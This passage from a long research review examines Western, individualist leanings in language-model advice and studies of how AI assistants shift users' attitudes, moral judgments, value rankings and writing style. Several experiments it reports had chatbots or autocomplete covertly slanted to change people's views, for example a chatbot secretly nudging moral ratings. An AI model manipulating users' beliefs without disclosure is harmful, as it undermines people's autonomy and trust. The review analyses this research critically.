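| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
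| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.70 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

According to the audit, the gap is largest in Nigeria and India, but Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India. Advice for India averaged 3.04, almost exactly the score judges were supposed to give balanced advice, while advice for the United States averaged 4.23, so the models did not give everyone the same individualist advice. If every country had received advice at the overall average of 3.81, Nigeria's gap would still have been +1.76 and Japan's −0.30. Most of the difference between those two countries' gaps therefore comes from the anchors.

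For Nigeria, a third of the answers also came from version 2, which was in English and didn't mention a country, so it gave the models no indication that the user was Nigerian.

The advice scores are more useful than the gaps, but they also have weaknesses. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.575, so they shared only about a third of their variation. Averaging the scores reduces random disagreement but not any bias the judges share, and they may share some because both are language models trained in much the same way as the models they judged. The judges also knew each user's country, which could have influenced their scores. The effect was probably small, because advice on the unlabelled English dilemmas scored 4.17 when the judges thought the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when they thought the user was American.

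The dilemmas are worded in ways that encourage individualist answers, although the audit calls them symmetrical. The woman writes that she doesn't want to give up her career, the student feels suffocated, and a doctor has already recommended therapy to the person whose family objects to it. A wise relative in Delhi might well side with any of them, regardless of how the average Indian answers survey questions.

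These problems affect comparisons between dilemmas less. Judging from the published figures, advice about the woman's career and the arranged marriage scored about 4.2 or 4.3, while advice about the manager scored about 3.1, the lowest of the ten. The models encouraged people to follow their own wishes in marriage but to be careful at work. The employee in Osaka who wants to refuse a weekend project has a problem at work, so a skew in advice about marriage may not extend to that case.

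### Chinese models and American values

If training text or the developers' outlook causes the skew, models from Chinese companies might express Chinese values. Haslett and colleagues tested this with ten models from China and ten from the United States. The models answered a 36-item questionnaire about moral principles such as care, loyalty and purity, and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of about 1,000 people for the questionnaire and 5,000 for the survey, roughly half Chinese and half American.

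All 20 models answered more like the American participants than the Chinese participants. On the survey questions, their similarity to the Americans was higher by 0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1. This difference was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese participants were, and less accepting of corporal punishment.

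The moral questionnaire is weaker evidence because it doesn't separate the two populations cleanly. The average of the Chinese answers was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, though every model leaned considerably further towards the Americans than that average did.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, used Hofstede's questionnaire and got a similar result. They measured how far a model was from a country by adding up the differences between their scores on Hofstede's six scales. In English, two DeepSeek models were 68.5 and 76.25 points from the United States, about as close as GPT-5 at 76.75, and neither was close to China. GPT-4, an older American model, was closer to China than to the United States.

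Other researchers report that models reflect the culture of their country of origin. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, gave psychological scales to two versions each of ChatGPT and ErnieBot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. Both chatbots' answers largely matched the norms, values and habits of thought of their home cultures. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, found that Western models' answers favored autonomy, while Chinese models' answers favored harmony. They think both the training text and the human feedback contribute to this difference.

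Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the researchers ask different questions. Suppose that Chinese people average 30 on some scale and Americans 70, while an American model scores 72 and a Chinese model 62. The Chinese model is closer to Chinese people than the American model is, but it is still much closer to Americans. Haslett's team did find small differences of this kind. Tan's team also tested older models, ErnieBot 3.5 and 4, while Haslett's team tested Ernie 4.5 and other newer Chinese models, which may have learned more from English text or from American models.

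Training text could still explain the results for Chinese models, because a company in Beijing can train on a great deal of English. But the results suggest that a company's nationality is a poor guide to its model's values. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, tested ten models and found that all gave much the same pattern of answers, wherever the models came from. The answers were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance. They fitted best with the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, so "Western" may not be quite the right word for the skew.

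### How much depends on the question

Nguyen and Ahmad argue that the Western cluster may say more about the survey than about the training text. They put the ten questions of the cultural map to 12 models, with 30 versions of the instructions that varied in tone and wording. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

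If a model's answers to a ten-point question have a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs and 1.0 between wordings, and the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1.2, the ratio is (0.5 + 1.0) / 1.2, or 1.25. A ratio above 1 means that the model's own answers vary more than the models differ from each other. This was true in 49 of the 117 cases that Nguyen and Ahmad could calculate (42 per cent). Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, which is about the distance between some countries.

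All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, including four Chinese ones, landed in the half that stands for self-expression. They take this as a sign that their method pushes every model in the same direction. They asked everything in English, and the instructions told the model to answer as an average or typical human. They also point to AceGPT, a model developed for Arabic speakers, which did not move towards Arab countries. But AceGPT refused to answer the question about national pride, so they could not place it properly.

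A high noise-to-signal ratio makes it unwise to rank models, but it doesn't rule out a skew they share. If every model rated the justifiability of homosexuality 9 or 10 out of 10 and a country's people averaged 3, the models would differ so little that the ratio could easily exceed 1, yet they would all be far from the people's average. The use of English can't fully explain the skew, since Vicario and colleagues found a Western lean with questions in local languages.

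Changing a question's format can also shift a model's answer by more than answers typically differ between countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. When they reversed the order of the options, or asked for a number instead of the words, the models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

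In another test, GPT-4o compared saving lives in different countries. When it had to choose, it appeared to value some nationalities above others, as an earlier team had reported. This apparent bias disappeared when it could answer "no preference", which it did every time.

Khan's team also had the models do a task closer to everyday use, rating job application letters rewritten to express opposite ends of Hofstede's scales, such as individualist and collectivist versions. The models' average preferences changed on three of the six scales when the team asked for reasons before the rating. Advice may therefore be as sensitive to wording as survey answers are. The ten-country audit used only one wording of each dilemma, so it can't show whether rewording would have changed the advice.

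### Changing the language or naming a country

Users who want advice that suits their own society can write in their own language or say where they live, and naming the country generally has the larger effect. In the ten-country audit, advice on dilemmas written in the local language scored 3.94 on average when no country was named and 3.74 when one was. Advice on English dilemmas that named the country scored 3.71. When the country was named, using the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, by 0.14 points each.

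Survey tests show the same pattern. Across the six models in Luther and Brown's comparison of China and the United States, asking in Chinese brought the answers 15 per cent closer to China's scores than asking in English. Asking in English but telling the model to answer as a Chinese person brought them 30 per cent closer, but doing both brought them only 22 per cent closer. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also found that combining the two worked no better than naming the culture in English. Neither method removed the models' underlying lean.

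The language of a request affects which society the advice seems to assume. Jain and Chopra wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, without any cultural details, and gave them to five small or medium-sized open models in six languages. After translating the answers into English, they asked another model which culture each one reflected. It usually picked a culture associated with the language of the request. But the answers in Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili were worse than those in English, so users of those languages could get advice that is more locally relevant but lower in quality. The quality gap may be smaller with the strongest current models, which score nearly as well in many other languages as in English.

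Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular culture can produce a stereotype instead of an accurate picture. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) asked eight models to answer as people from six countries. Seven moved closer overall to the countries they were asked to represent, but Llama 3.1 moved further away. When the models answered as French people, their total distance from France's scores grew by about 14 per cent, and every model was closer to the United States than to France. Khan and colleagues found that models remained further from the people of any country than those people were from each other, even with instructions tuned on real survey answers.

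In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) looked for this problem in advice. They put 600 online forum questions about work, friends, relationships and family to eight models in two ways. In one, the model read and answered the question in one of 12 languages, and the researchers translated the answer into English. In the other, the model answered in English as a "native speaker" of that language.

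One question concerned a boyfriend who answers all criticism by saying that he didn't mean it. In Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to improve the relationship. When imitating a Korean speaker writing in English, it suggested telling him that they would solve nothing if he kept falling back on his intentions. Across the experiment, when the models imitated native speakers, their answers contained more warm and sociable words but showed less attention to the other person's feelings and gave less practical help. They also favoured confrontation more often when the choice was between confronting someone, withdrawing and finding a less direct approach.

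These differences show that asking for a "Korean speaker's" advice is no substitute for asking in Korean. No Koreans judged the answers, so it's unclear which version they would prefer. Some of the differences may also come from translation.

The employee in Osaka might therefore do better to describe the situation than to name the country. In the ten-country audit, adding "I am from Japan" to the Japanese dilemmas lowered their average score from 3.90 to 3.63. The drop could reflect a sensible adjustment or a stereotype about Japan, and nobody can tell which without asking Japanese people what they think of the advice. A sentence about how the manager usually takes bad news would give the model more specific information.

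### Models built for one society

Kan and colleagues recommend models aligned with local values, but building a model locally has not reliably produced that alignment so far. DeepSeek's models stayed close to American survey answers, and AceGPT could not be placed on the cultural map. Sarvam-m's better answers in Hindi are encouraging, but they could be due only to its better command of the language.

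A model that did match its country's average values would also risk stereotyping people. The Indian woman who wants to keep her job presumably disagrees with many of the people around her, and advice based on the average Indian's values might suit her husband better than her. People whose values differ from the local norm may often be the ones who most need advice about family conflicts. Developers therefore have to decide whether a local model should base its advice on the majority's values or use knowledge of those values to help people who don't share them.

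Tan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a cultural match helps users. In an experiment on creative problems, people came up with more useful solutions to local tasks, but not global ones, when the AI's cultural background matched their own. The match did not make their solutions more novel. The researchers attribute the benefit to psychological flow, or absorption in a task. They found the same results in a field study that used reports from employees and their supervisors.

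Shared values are only one possible reason for this. An AI with information about local shops, holidays and regulations would also help more with local problems than with global ones, and people would get absorbed more easily in a conversation without misunderstandings about such things. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give everyone the same local facts and vary only the values the AI expresses.

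## Whether users take on the values in the advice

Advice from an AI can change the text a person submits, their attitude on one issue, or how they rank values such as ambition and loyalty. If the employee in Osaka sends a blunt refusal and also comes to think that blunt refusals to managers are fine, their attitude has changed. A change in ranking would affect more situations, because someone who now puts their own plans ahead of the group's would presumably do so with family and friends too. Several experiments show that an AI can change attitudes, at least when researchers tell it to. The evidence on rankings comes from one experiment with 200 Americans, and the change had largely faded by their next task.

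### Writing with a slanted assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) measured text and attitudes separately. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had set the assistant to favor one side without telling participants. About half of the people using it got suggestions arguing that social media is good for society, and the rest got suggestions arguing that it is bad.

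Independent judges found that people who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone, and the average opinion in their posts differed by about 0.5 standard deviations. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, against 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. Attitudes moved by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, less than half as much as the posts. Someone who judged people's beliefs by their posts would therefore have greatly overestimated the change.

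Laziness explains only some of the effect on the posts. People who finished fastest leaned most towards the assistant's side, but those who took four to six minutes still differed from the control group by 0.34 standard deviations. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. Few noticed the slant. Among participants the assistant disagreed with, 30 per cent said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 10 per cent of those it agreed with. The assistant also seems to have affected people's memories, since participants' accounts of what they had thought before the task shifted slightly towards its side.

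In March 2026, Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Mor Naaman, who also worked on the 2023 experiment, published a larger test in *Science Advances*. The 2,582 participants (Asia Business Daily, *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*) wrote about issues such as the death penalty, standardized testing and whether felons should vote (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Their attitudes again moved towards the AI's side, and most of them did not notice.

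The team's comparisons also help explain how this happens. Jakesch and colleagues had suggested that people may infer their opinions from what they have just written. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Scientific American reports that in the newer experiment attitudes moved even among people who used none of the suggested text. People who ignore suggestions may differ from those who accept them, though, so this comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups. Reading the arguments is not the whole explanation either. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that interactive suggestions moved attitudes more than the same arguments in a static list. A suggestion that appears while someone is still writing a sentence may be harder to ignore than one on a list.

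Warning people about the bias did not protect them. A general warning may not much help someone who finds each suggestion reasonable.

A label showing where an AI comes from may not help much more. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot for three rounds, either on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. The researchers introduced the chatbot to some participants as the American "DiscoveryAI" and to others as the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's opinion. Before the debate, participants trusted the "Chinese" chatbot less in its intentions, though not in its competence. But it changed their minds just as much. The experiment tested only the label, since neither chatbot expressed Chinese values.

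### When nobody tells the model to persuade

Researchers deliberately slanted the AI in all of these experiments, but most people who ask a chatbot for advice use one that has not been told to persuade them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) came closer to ordinary use, as it tested models without instructing them to persuade anyone. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, five American and one Chinese, from DeepSeek. Most participants discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy and voting, while a control group talked about travel. About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

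Hewitt and colleagues compared these changes with the results of deliberative polls. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and then answers the original questions again. The proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the chats, and the control group showed no such pattern. This suggests a more favourable reading of AI influence, that people change their minds because they learn something rather than because they absorb the model's outlook.

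The resemblance was only partial, because the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the chats left it about the same. The polls' participants were American, so the results cannot show where informed discussion would lead people in Japan or Nigeria.

The six models did not differ significantly overall in how they changed people's views. A model's culture may still matter, because DeepSeek's model may lean towards American values too, as Chinese models did in the tests by Haslett and colleagues.

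### Moral judgments two weeks later

Most of these experiments measured attitudes within minutes of the conversation, but *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also followed up after two weeks. Its 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. These included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler because the pupil fell asleep.

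After rating each act, participants spent five minutes talking in Chinese to a chatbot based on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed what had happened and, without saying so, tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, it talked about neutral subjects, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated all eight acts once more about two weeks later.

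| What the chatbot tried to do | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the judgment stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Make it more lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Nothing, neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effects lasted and even grew. The immediate change is fairly convincing, but the growth is doubtful. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and unusually high or low ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time. To check for this, the researchers looked separately at high and low ratings of acts that participants had not discussed. These ratings had not changed right after the chat, but two weeks later the high ones, which were the lenient judgments, had fallen noticeably. For lenient judgments, the difference between discussed and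 undiscussed acts therefore shrank during the two weeks. The study could have distinguished persuasion from drift if the chatbot had pushed half of the ratings away from the middle.

The control conversations were about other subjects, so the experiment also can't separate the effect of the chatbot's persuasion from the effect of thinking about an act for five minutes. Thinking alone might moderate an extreme judgment.

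The title refers to "moral values", but the participants judged particular acts, as did those in the 12-country experiment on moral advice. Someone can become more forgiving of one manager's nepotism without caring less about fairness. The effect was narrow even within these cases, since the participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed little and inconsistently.

### The value compass experiment

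Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured the ranking of values itself. Each of their 200 American participants went through three rounds. In every round, they read a dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote at least 30 words of advice to that person, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. The dilemmas involved:

- a better-paid job in another city, for someone whose partner likes the city where they live
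- an 18-year-old who wants to be a personal trainer and whose stepfather wants him to study law
- a 23-year-old who has agreed to rent a home two hours away, although his family relies on his money and his care for a younger sibling

AI was involved only in the second round, when 150 participants discussed the dilemma with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, 50 with each, for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" that helps people reason but never recommends a decision or argues for particular values. The remaining 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed text of about 350 words in the same interface and could not reply. The researchers had compiled this text from the three models' restatements of considerations already in the dilemma.

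Schwartz's questionnaire on basic values consists of short portraits of people, such as someone who wants to be successful, and participants rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. They saw 19 new portraits in every round. Seven were about openness to change (such as independence and new experiences) or self-enhancement (achievement and power), which together make up personal focus. Ten were about conservation (such as tradition and security) or self-transcendence (concern for other people and the wider world), which make up social focus. The other two did not count directly towards the score, which comes down to

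personal-focus score = average of the seven personal ratings − average of the ten social ratings

Suppose a participant's seven personal ratings add up to 28 and the ten social ratings add up to 44. The averages are 4.0 and 4.4, so the score is −0.4, which means the participant rates social values slightly higher. If the participant later rates three of the personal portraits one point higher and everything else the same, the personal average rises to 31 ÷ 7, or about 4.43. The score is then about +0.03, which means the participant now rates personal values very slightly higher.

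Compared with the control group, scores rose by an average of about 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) after a conversation with ChatGPT, 0.38 points (0.46) with Claude and 0.31 points (0.37) with Gemini. All three groups started on the social side and ended the second round on the personal side. According to Rahman and colleagues, earlier experiments that set out to change people's values had effects of roughly the same size.

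The shift came mainly from higher ratings of the self-enhancement portraits, which are about achievement and power. Participants' average ratings for concern about others fell by at most 0.2 points, so by their own account they did not become much less caring.

Participants' value rankings moved in the same direction but did not become detectably more alike. This can happen when people shift by similar amounts, which leaves the differences between them unchanged. Their written advice did not become more alike either, although each person's advice contained more words and ideas from their own conversation than from another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. How much participants borrowed from their own conversations did not explain how far their values moved.

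### How long a shift in values lasts

In the third round, participants read a new dilemma and wrote advice without AI. Their scores were within 0.08 points of the control group's, and none of the remaining differences was statistically significant. The round took most people about six minutes, which means much of the effect faded quickly.

About a third of the closing of the gap came from the control group, whose score rose by 0.11 points between the second and third rounds, while scores in the three AI groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points. Neither the people who had talked to an AI nor the control group quite returned to their starting scores. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more, so it could have missed a small lasting effect.

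Some changes in values last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which Sharon Arieli and her team used a 30-minute exercise to encourage people to value helping others, and the effects were still detectable four weeks later. But that exercise addressed the value directly, while a chat about a stranger's job offer may only bring ambition to mind for a while.

A brief shift in values can still have lasting consequences if someone makes a decision during it. A person who accepts a job in another city right after the conversation can't easily reverse that decision when their priorities return to normal. Frequent users might also experience the same nudge several times a day. Nobody has tested whether the effects add up over months or whether people get used to the nudges.

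### What the value compass experiment leaves open

All the participants were American, so the experiment cannot show that foreign values reach users through AI. If commercial models lean towards American values, the conversations may have moved the participants further in a direction their own culture already encourages. The advice would be less familiar to someone in Osaka or Lagos, who might therefore shift more or might resist it.

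It is also unclear whether the models' values caused the shift. Rahman and colleagues link the shift to earlier findings that language models favour Western, individualist values, but they did not compare models with different values, which would test this directly. All three models had the same instructions and moved people in nearly the same direction.

The conversation itself could have caused the effect. Participants who talked to a model spent about four minutes longer on the second round than the control group, and they wrote messages while the control group only read. All three dilemmas involve someone whose own plans conflict with other people's wishes, and discussing such plans at length might make anyone think about ambition. Talking to a thoughtful stranger, or writing alone for a few more minutes, might have had the same effect. The control group also read text from the same three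 models, so any effect of just reading such text would have been present in both groups.

Participants rated all three models favourably, but their ratings of qualities such as likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness explained only 7.5 per cent of the differences in how far their values moved, and even that could be due to chance.

### Evidence from outside the West

Searches up to early December 2026 found no experiment outside the West that measured how users ranked their values before and after using an AI. Teng's participants were in Hong Kong, but they judged acts rather than ranking their values, and the model they talked to was Chinese. Jeripity Venkata examined advice for ten countries but did not measure its effect on readers.

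The closest test is *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran the same experiment with 554 people in Britain and 250 in Kenya, using an open model from OpenAI. In the most effective version, the chatbot took participants through a story in which they had to leave home and cross a border, and asked what they thought and felt. A control group chatted about cats and dogs.

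On a scale from 0 to 100, the role-play raised support for helping refugees by 12.6 points in Kenya and 9.7 in Britain, compared with the control group. The difference between the countries is no larger than its standard error, so it is not evidence that Kenyans are easier to influence. In both countries, the role-play also raised support more than a flyer with facts about refugees did.

Participants became more willing to help refugees, but their general impressions of refugees, such as how warm and trustworthy they seemed, did not detectably change in either country. If one attitude can move this much while a closely related one does not, it would be rash to infer from the first that someone's whole ranking of values has changed.

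The researchers tested only in Britain whether the effects lasted, using a new group of 554 people. After two weeks, the role-play's estimated effect was 5.9 points on support for refugees and 9.6 points on support for policies that help them. Neither effect was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but both were similar in size to the effects right after the chat. The results are therefore compatible with either a lasting change or no lasting change.

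These results suggest that an American model can change attitudes in an African country when someone instructs it to. The researchers chose the goal and wrote the prompts, so the results don't show how the same model would affect the values of Kenyans who simply asked it for advice. Also, 88 per cent of the Kenyan participants were under 35.

### A trial that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether users take on the values in AI advice by using one model and varying only the slant of its advice. This would be better than giving some people in Japan an American model and others a Chinese one. The results of that comparison would be hard to interpret, because the two models might express much the same values and would differ in many other ways, such as their command of Japanese.

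Researchers could recruit people in Japan and the United States who want help with everyday personal decisions, and randomly assign them to one of four groups for two months:

- an assistant that leans towards personal choice
- the same assistant, with the same local information, leaning towards obligations to others
- an ordinary commercial assistant
- no AI, but a few minutes of writing about each decision

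Before the trial, people from each country would read samples of the advice without knowing which assistant wrote them. They would check that the two slanted versions differ in values but not in quality, and that a sensible person there might give either version's advice. These checks would also limit the risk of harming participants, who would be making real decisions.

If the employee in Osaka took part, the researchers could examine the text of the employee's messages to the manager. They could measure the employee's attitude by asking whether it is acceptable to refuse weekend work. To measure how the employee ranks values, they could use Schwartz's portraits in a seemingly unrelated survey before the trial, at its end, and three months after the employee loses access to the assistant. They could also observe a decision that the employee never discussed with the AI, such as how to split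 a real sum of money with a relative.

If people take on an assistant's values, the two slanted groups should move apart, each towards its own assistant's values. If everyone who uses an assistant moves towards personal focus by the same amount, whatever its slant, the cause is more likely to be the conversation than the values in it. Comparing people who use the ordinary assistant with people who write alone would show how much today's products change people, since the slanted versions can only show what is possible. Because the researchers would compare Japanese participants with other Japanese participants, national habits in using rating scales would largely cancel out.

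The trial would have to be much larger than the value compass experiment. For the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, a rough rule is

people needed in each group = 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, similar to the immediate shift in the value compass experiment, requires 100 people per group. A lasting effect would probably be smaller, and detecting one of 0.2 standard deviations requires 400 per group. To find out whether the effect is 0.2 standard deviations larger in Japan than in the United States, the researchers would need about 800 people per group, or 6,400 in total, with four groups in each country. Adjusting for each person's values before the trial would reduce these numbers, but dropout over the five months would raise them.

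## What happens to people's writing when an AI from another culture suggests the words

An employee who sends an AI's draft sends a different text from the one they would have written, whatever they think of the draft. Researchers can compare such texts with what people write alone. When Indians and Americans wrote in English with the same autocomplete, their texts were more alike than those of Indians and Americans who wrote without it. Japanese and American office workers, writing in their own languages, kept most of the draft they received, whether it was direct or apologetic. Some of the researchers' statistics make these effects look more certain than they are. It is also hard to tell whether the texts became more Western or just more like an AI's.

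### Indians and Americans with the same autocomplete

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each participant wrote four texts of at least 50 words in English. Three were about their favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The topics follow Hofstede's picture of culture as an onion, with visible things such as food on the outside and values at the core.

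The researchers randomly chose who would write with help from GPT-4o. In the end, 36 Indians and 29 Americans had its help, and 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote alone. Whenever a writer with AI paused for a tenth of a second, the model suggested up to ten words in grey. The writer could press Tab to accept them or keep typing. The researchers gave the model the topic but not the writer's country.

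On average, 53 per cent of the text in the Indians' finished essays came from the AI, compared with 42 per cent in the Americans'. Indians accepted 25 per cent of the suggestions in an average task, and Americans accepted 19 per cent. Most of the rejected suggestions disappeared within half a second because the writer was still typing, so many people probably never read them.

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap between Indians and Americans than the earlier experiment had, using similar tasks and the same model. Among their 149 participants, the AI's share of the text averaged 44 per cent for Indians and 18 per cent for Americans. These averages include people who had seen information about the AI's values, but the gap was just as wide among those who had not, at 51 and 22 per cent. The Indian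 average is close to the earlier experiment's, but the American average is about half what it was there. Gao's team told participants it was collecting personal stories and asked them to use their own words, which may have affected Americans more.

Culture is only one possible reason for the difference. English is not the first language of most Indians, and Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-native writers found such suggestions more useful than native speakers did. The Indian and American participants also differed on eight of the ten values in a short version of Schwartz's survey, but the researchers did not check whether those values predicted how much AI text a person kept.

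Money may have mattered too. Everyone received 2 dollars, however long they took. The four tasks took Indians nearly 19 minutes without AI and 12 minutes with it, so using the suggestions raised their pay from about 6.50 to 10 dollars per hour of writing. Americans had the same incentive, but a dollar buys more in India.

Agarwal's team also concluded that the suggestions suited Indians less well, because Indians edited at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 59.4 per cent for Americans. The researchers tested this difference by drawing 100 random resamples of the tasks for each country and running a t-test on the 200 percentages. This treats every resample as new evidence, so drawing 10,000 per country would have made the test statistic about ten times as large with no additional essays. The difference of 4.1 percentage points could easily be due to chance,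 since its standard error is about 6 points for the actual sample of 144 Indian and 116 American tasks. Indians also accepted more suggestions, which gave them more chances to edit at least one.

### How much more alike the texts became

To compare essays, the researchers used a model that turns each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning and to some extent its style. The similarity between two embeddings ranges from −1 to 1. The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's essay on the same topic was 0.48 when both wrote without AI and 0.54 when both used it. Similarity also rose among Indians and among Americans, though by less.

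The test of this result treated 6,960 pairs of essays as independent observations, although they came from only 118 people. Among people who wrote alone, every American essay appears in 24 pairs, one for each Indian, so one American with an unusual style would lower the similarity of 96 pairs across the four topics. The increase of 0.06 may well be real, but the tiny reported p-value means little. The researchers could have randomly reshuffled people between the AI and unaided groups thousands of times, keeping each person's four essays together, and counted how often an increase this large appeared by chance.

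The researchers also trained a program to guess a writer's country from the embedding. It was right for 90.6 per cent of the essays people wrote alone and 83.5 per cent of those they wrote with AI. Its accuracy fell further on the leave emails, from 82.9 per cent to 60 per cent, where guessing "Indian" every time would have scored 55 per cent. The drop for the essays could partly reflect a change in subject, if the AI led people to write about different foods or celebrities. That is a less likely explanation for the emails, in which people rarely have reason to mention national dishes or heroes.

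The emails provide the best evidence in the experiment. Each person wrote only one, so the number of emails equals the number of people. The program identified about 44 of the 53 people who wrote without AI and 39 of the 65 who wrote with it. The difference between those rates is nearly three standard errors, which is fairly convincing even without the researchers' more elaborate test.

The convergence does not seem to come from the AI correcting Indians' English. A grammar checker found fewer errors in the essays written with AI, but the reduction was similar in both countries and statistically significant only for Americans. However, grammar checkers miss many differences between Indian and American English, such as a preference for more formal phrases.

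### Western style or AI style

Agarwal's team argues that the AI made Indians write more like Americans. To find the direction of the change, they compared essays written with AI in one country with essays written without it in the other. Indian essays written with AI were more similar to unaided American essays than unaided Indian essays were, by 0.22 standard deviations. The corresponding increase for American essays was 0.12. The team did not test whether the two increases differed. Indians had also kept more of the AI's text, so their essays had more opportunity to change.

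The increase of 0.12 suggests that generic phrasing, not only American phrasing, made the groups' writing more similar. GPT-4o's most common suggestions for the leave email included parts of "I hope this email finds you well" and "request a two-week leave". If an Indian and an American both accept these, their emails become more alike, but neither has necessarily adopted the other's way of writing.

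AI can also make Americans' writing less like other Americans' writing. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 who could use GPT-4o-mini, 27 relied on it heavily. Their essays formed a small cluster apart from those of people who wrote without AI, and more often took no side on the question. All the writers were American, so nationality cannot explain the difference.

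The same researchers had three newer models revise 86 student essays from 2021. The students' own revisions had changed the essays in various directions, but the models changed them in a common direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. When allowed to revise freely, the models cut pronoun use by 40 to 60 per cent, while the students had barely changed it. Indian and American writers who use AI only to tidy up grammar may therefore still lose some personal style.

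Vocabulary is some evidence that Indians moved towards an American norm. Indians repeated words more often than Americans when writing without AI, but used about as many different words as Americans when writing with it. Americans' variety of words did not change with AI. However, vocabulary is only one feature of style, and a wider vocabulary is not specifically American.

Testing a second AI that suggested Indian-style English could have separated the two explanations. If Indians' writing had become more like Americans' even with this assistant, generic AI phrasing would have been the more likely cause. Before the experiment, Agarwal's team asked GPT-4o for American suggestions, but these were much like its usual ones. With or without that request, the model defaulted to Western examples and switched to Indian ones once the text had an Indian context.

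### Diwali, biryani and sushi

The researchers illustrate the loss of cultural detail with pairs of essays by different Indian participants. One participant who wrote without AI about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who wrote with AI, described lights, sweets, family gatherings and a time of "happiness and warmth". In a pair of essays on biryani, a spiced rice dish, the participant without AI described a version from the Malabar coast made with nutmeg and served with lemon pickle and date chutney. The participant with AI praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices" and aromatic rice.

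The contrast is striking but incomplete. The AI-assisted Diwali essay also mentioned cleaning and painting the house to welcome prosperity, and lighting lamps, which it called by their Indian name, *diyas*. The other biryani essay named the Hyderabadi variety. The researchers chose these pairs as illustrations and did not publish a count of such details across all the essays, so readers can't tell how typical the pairs are.

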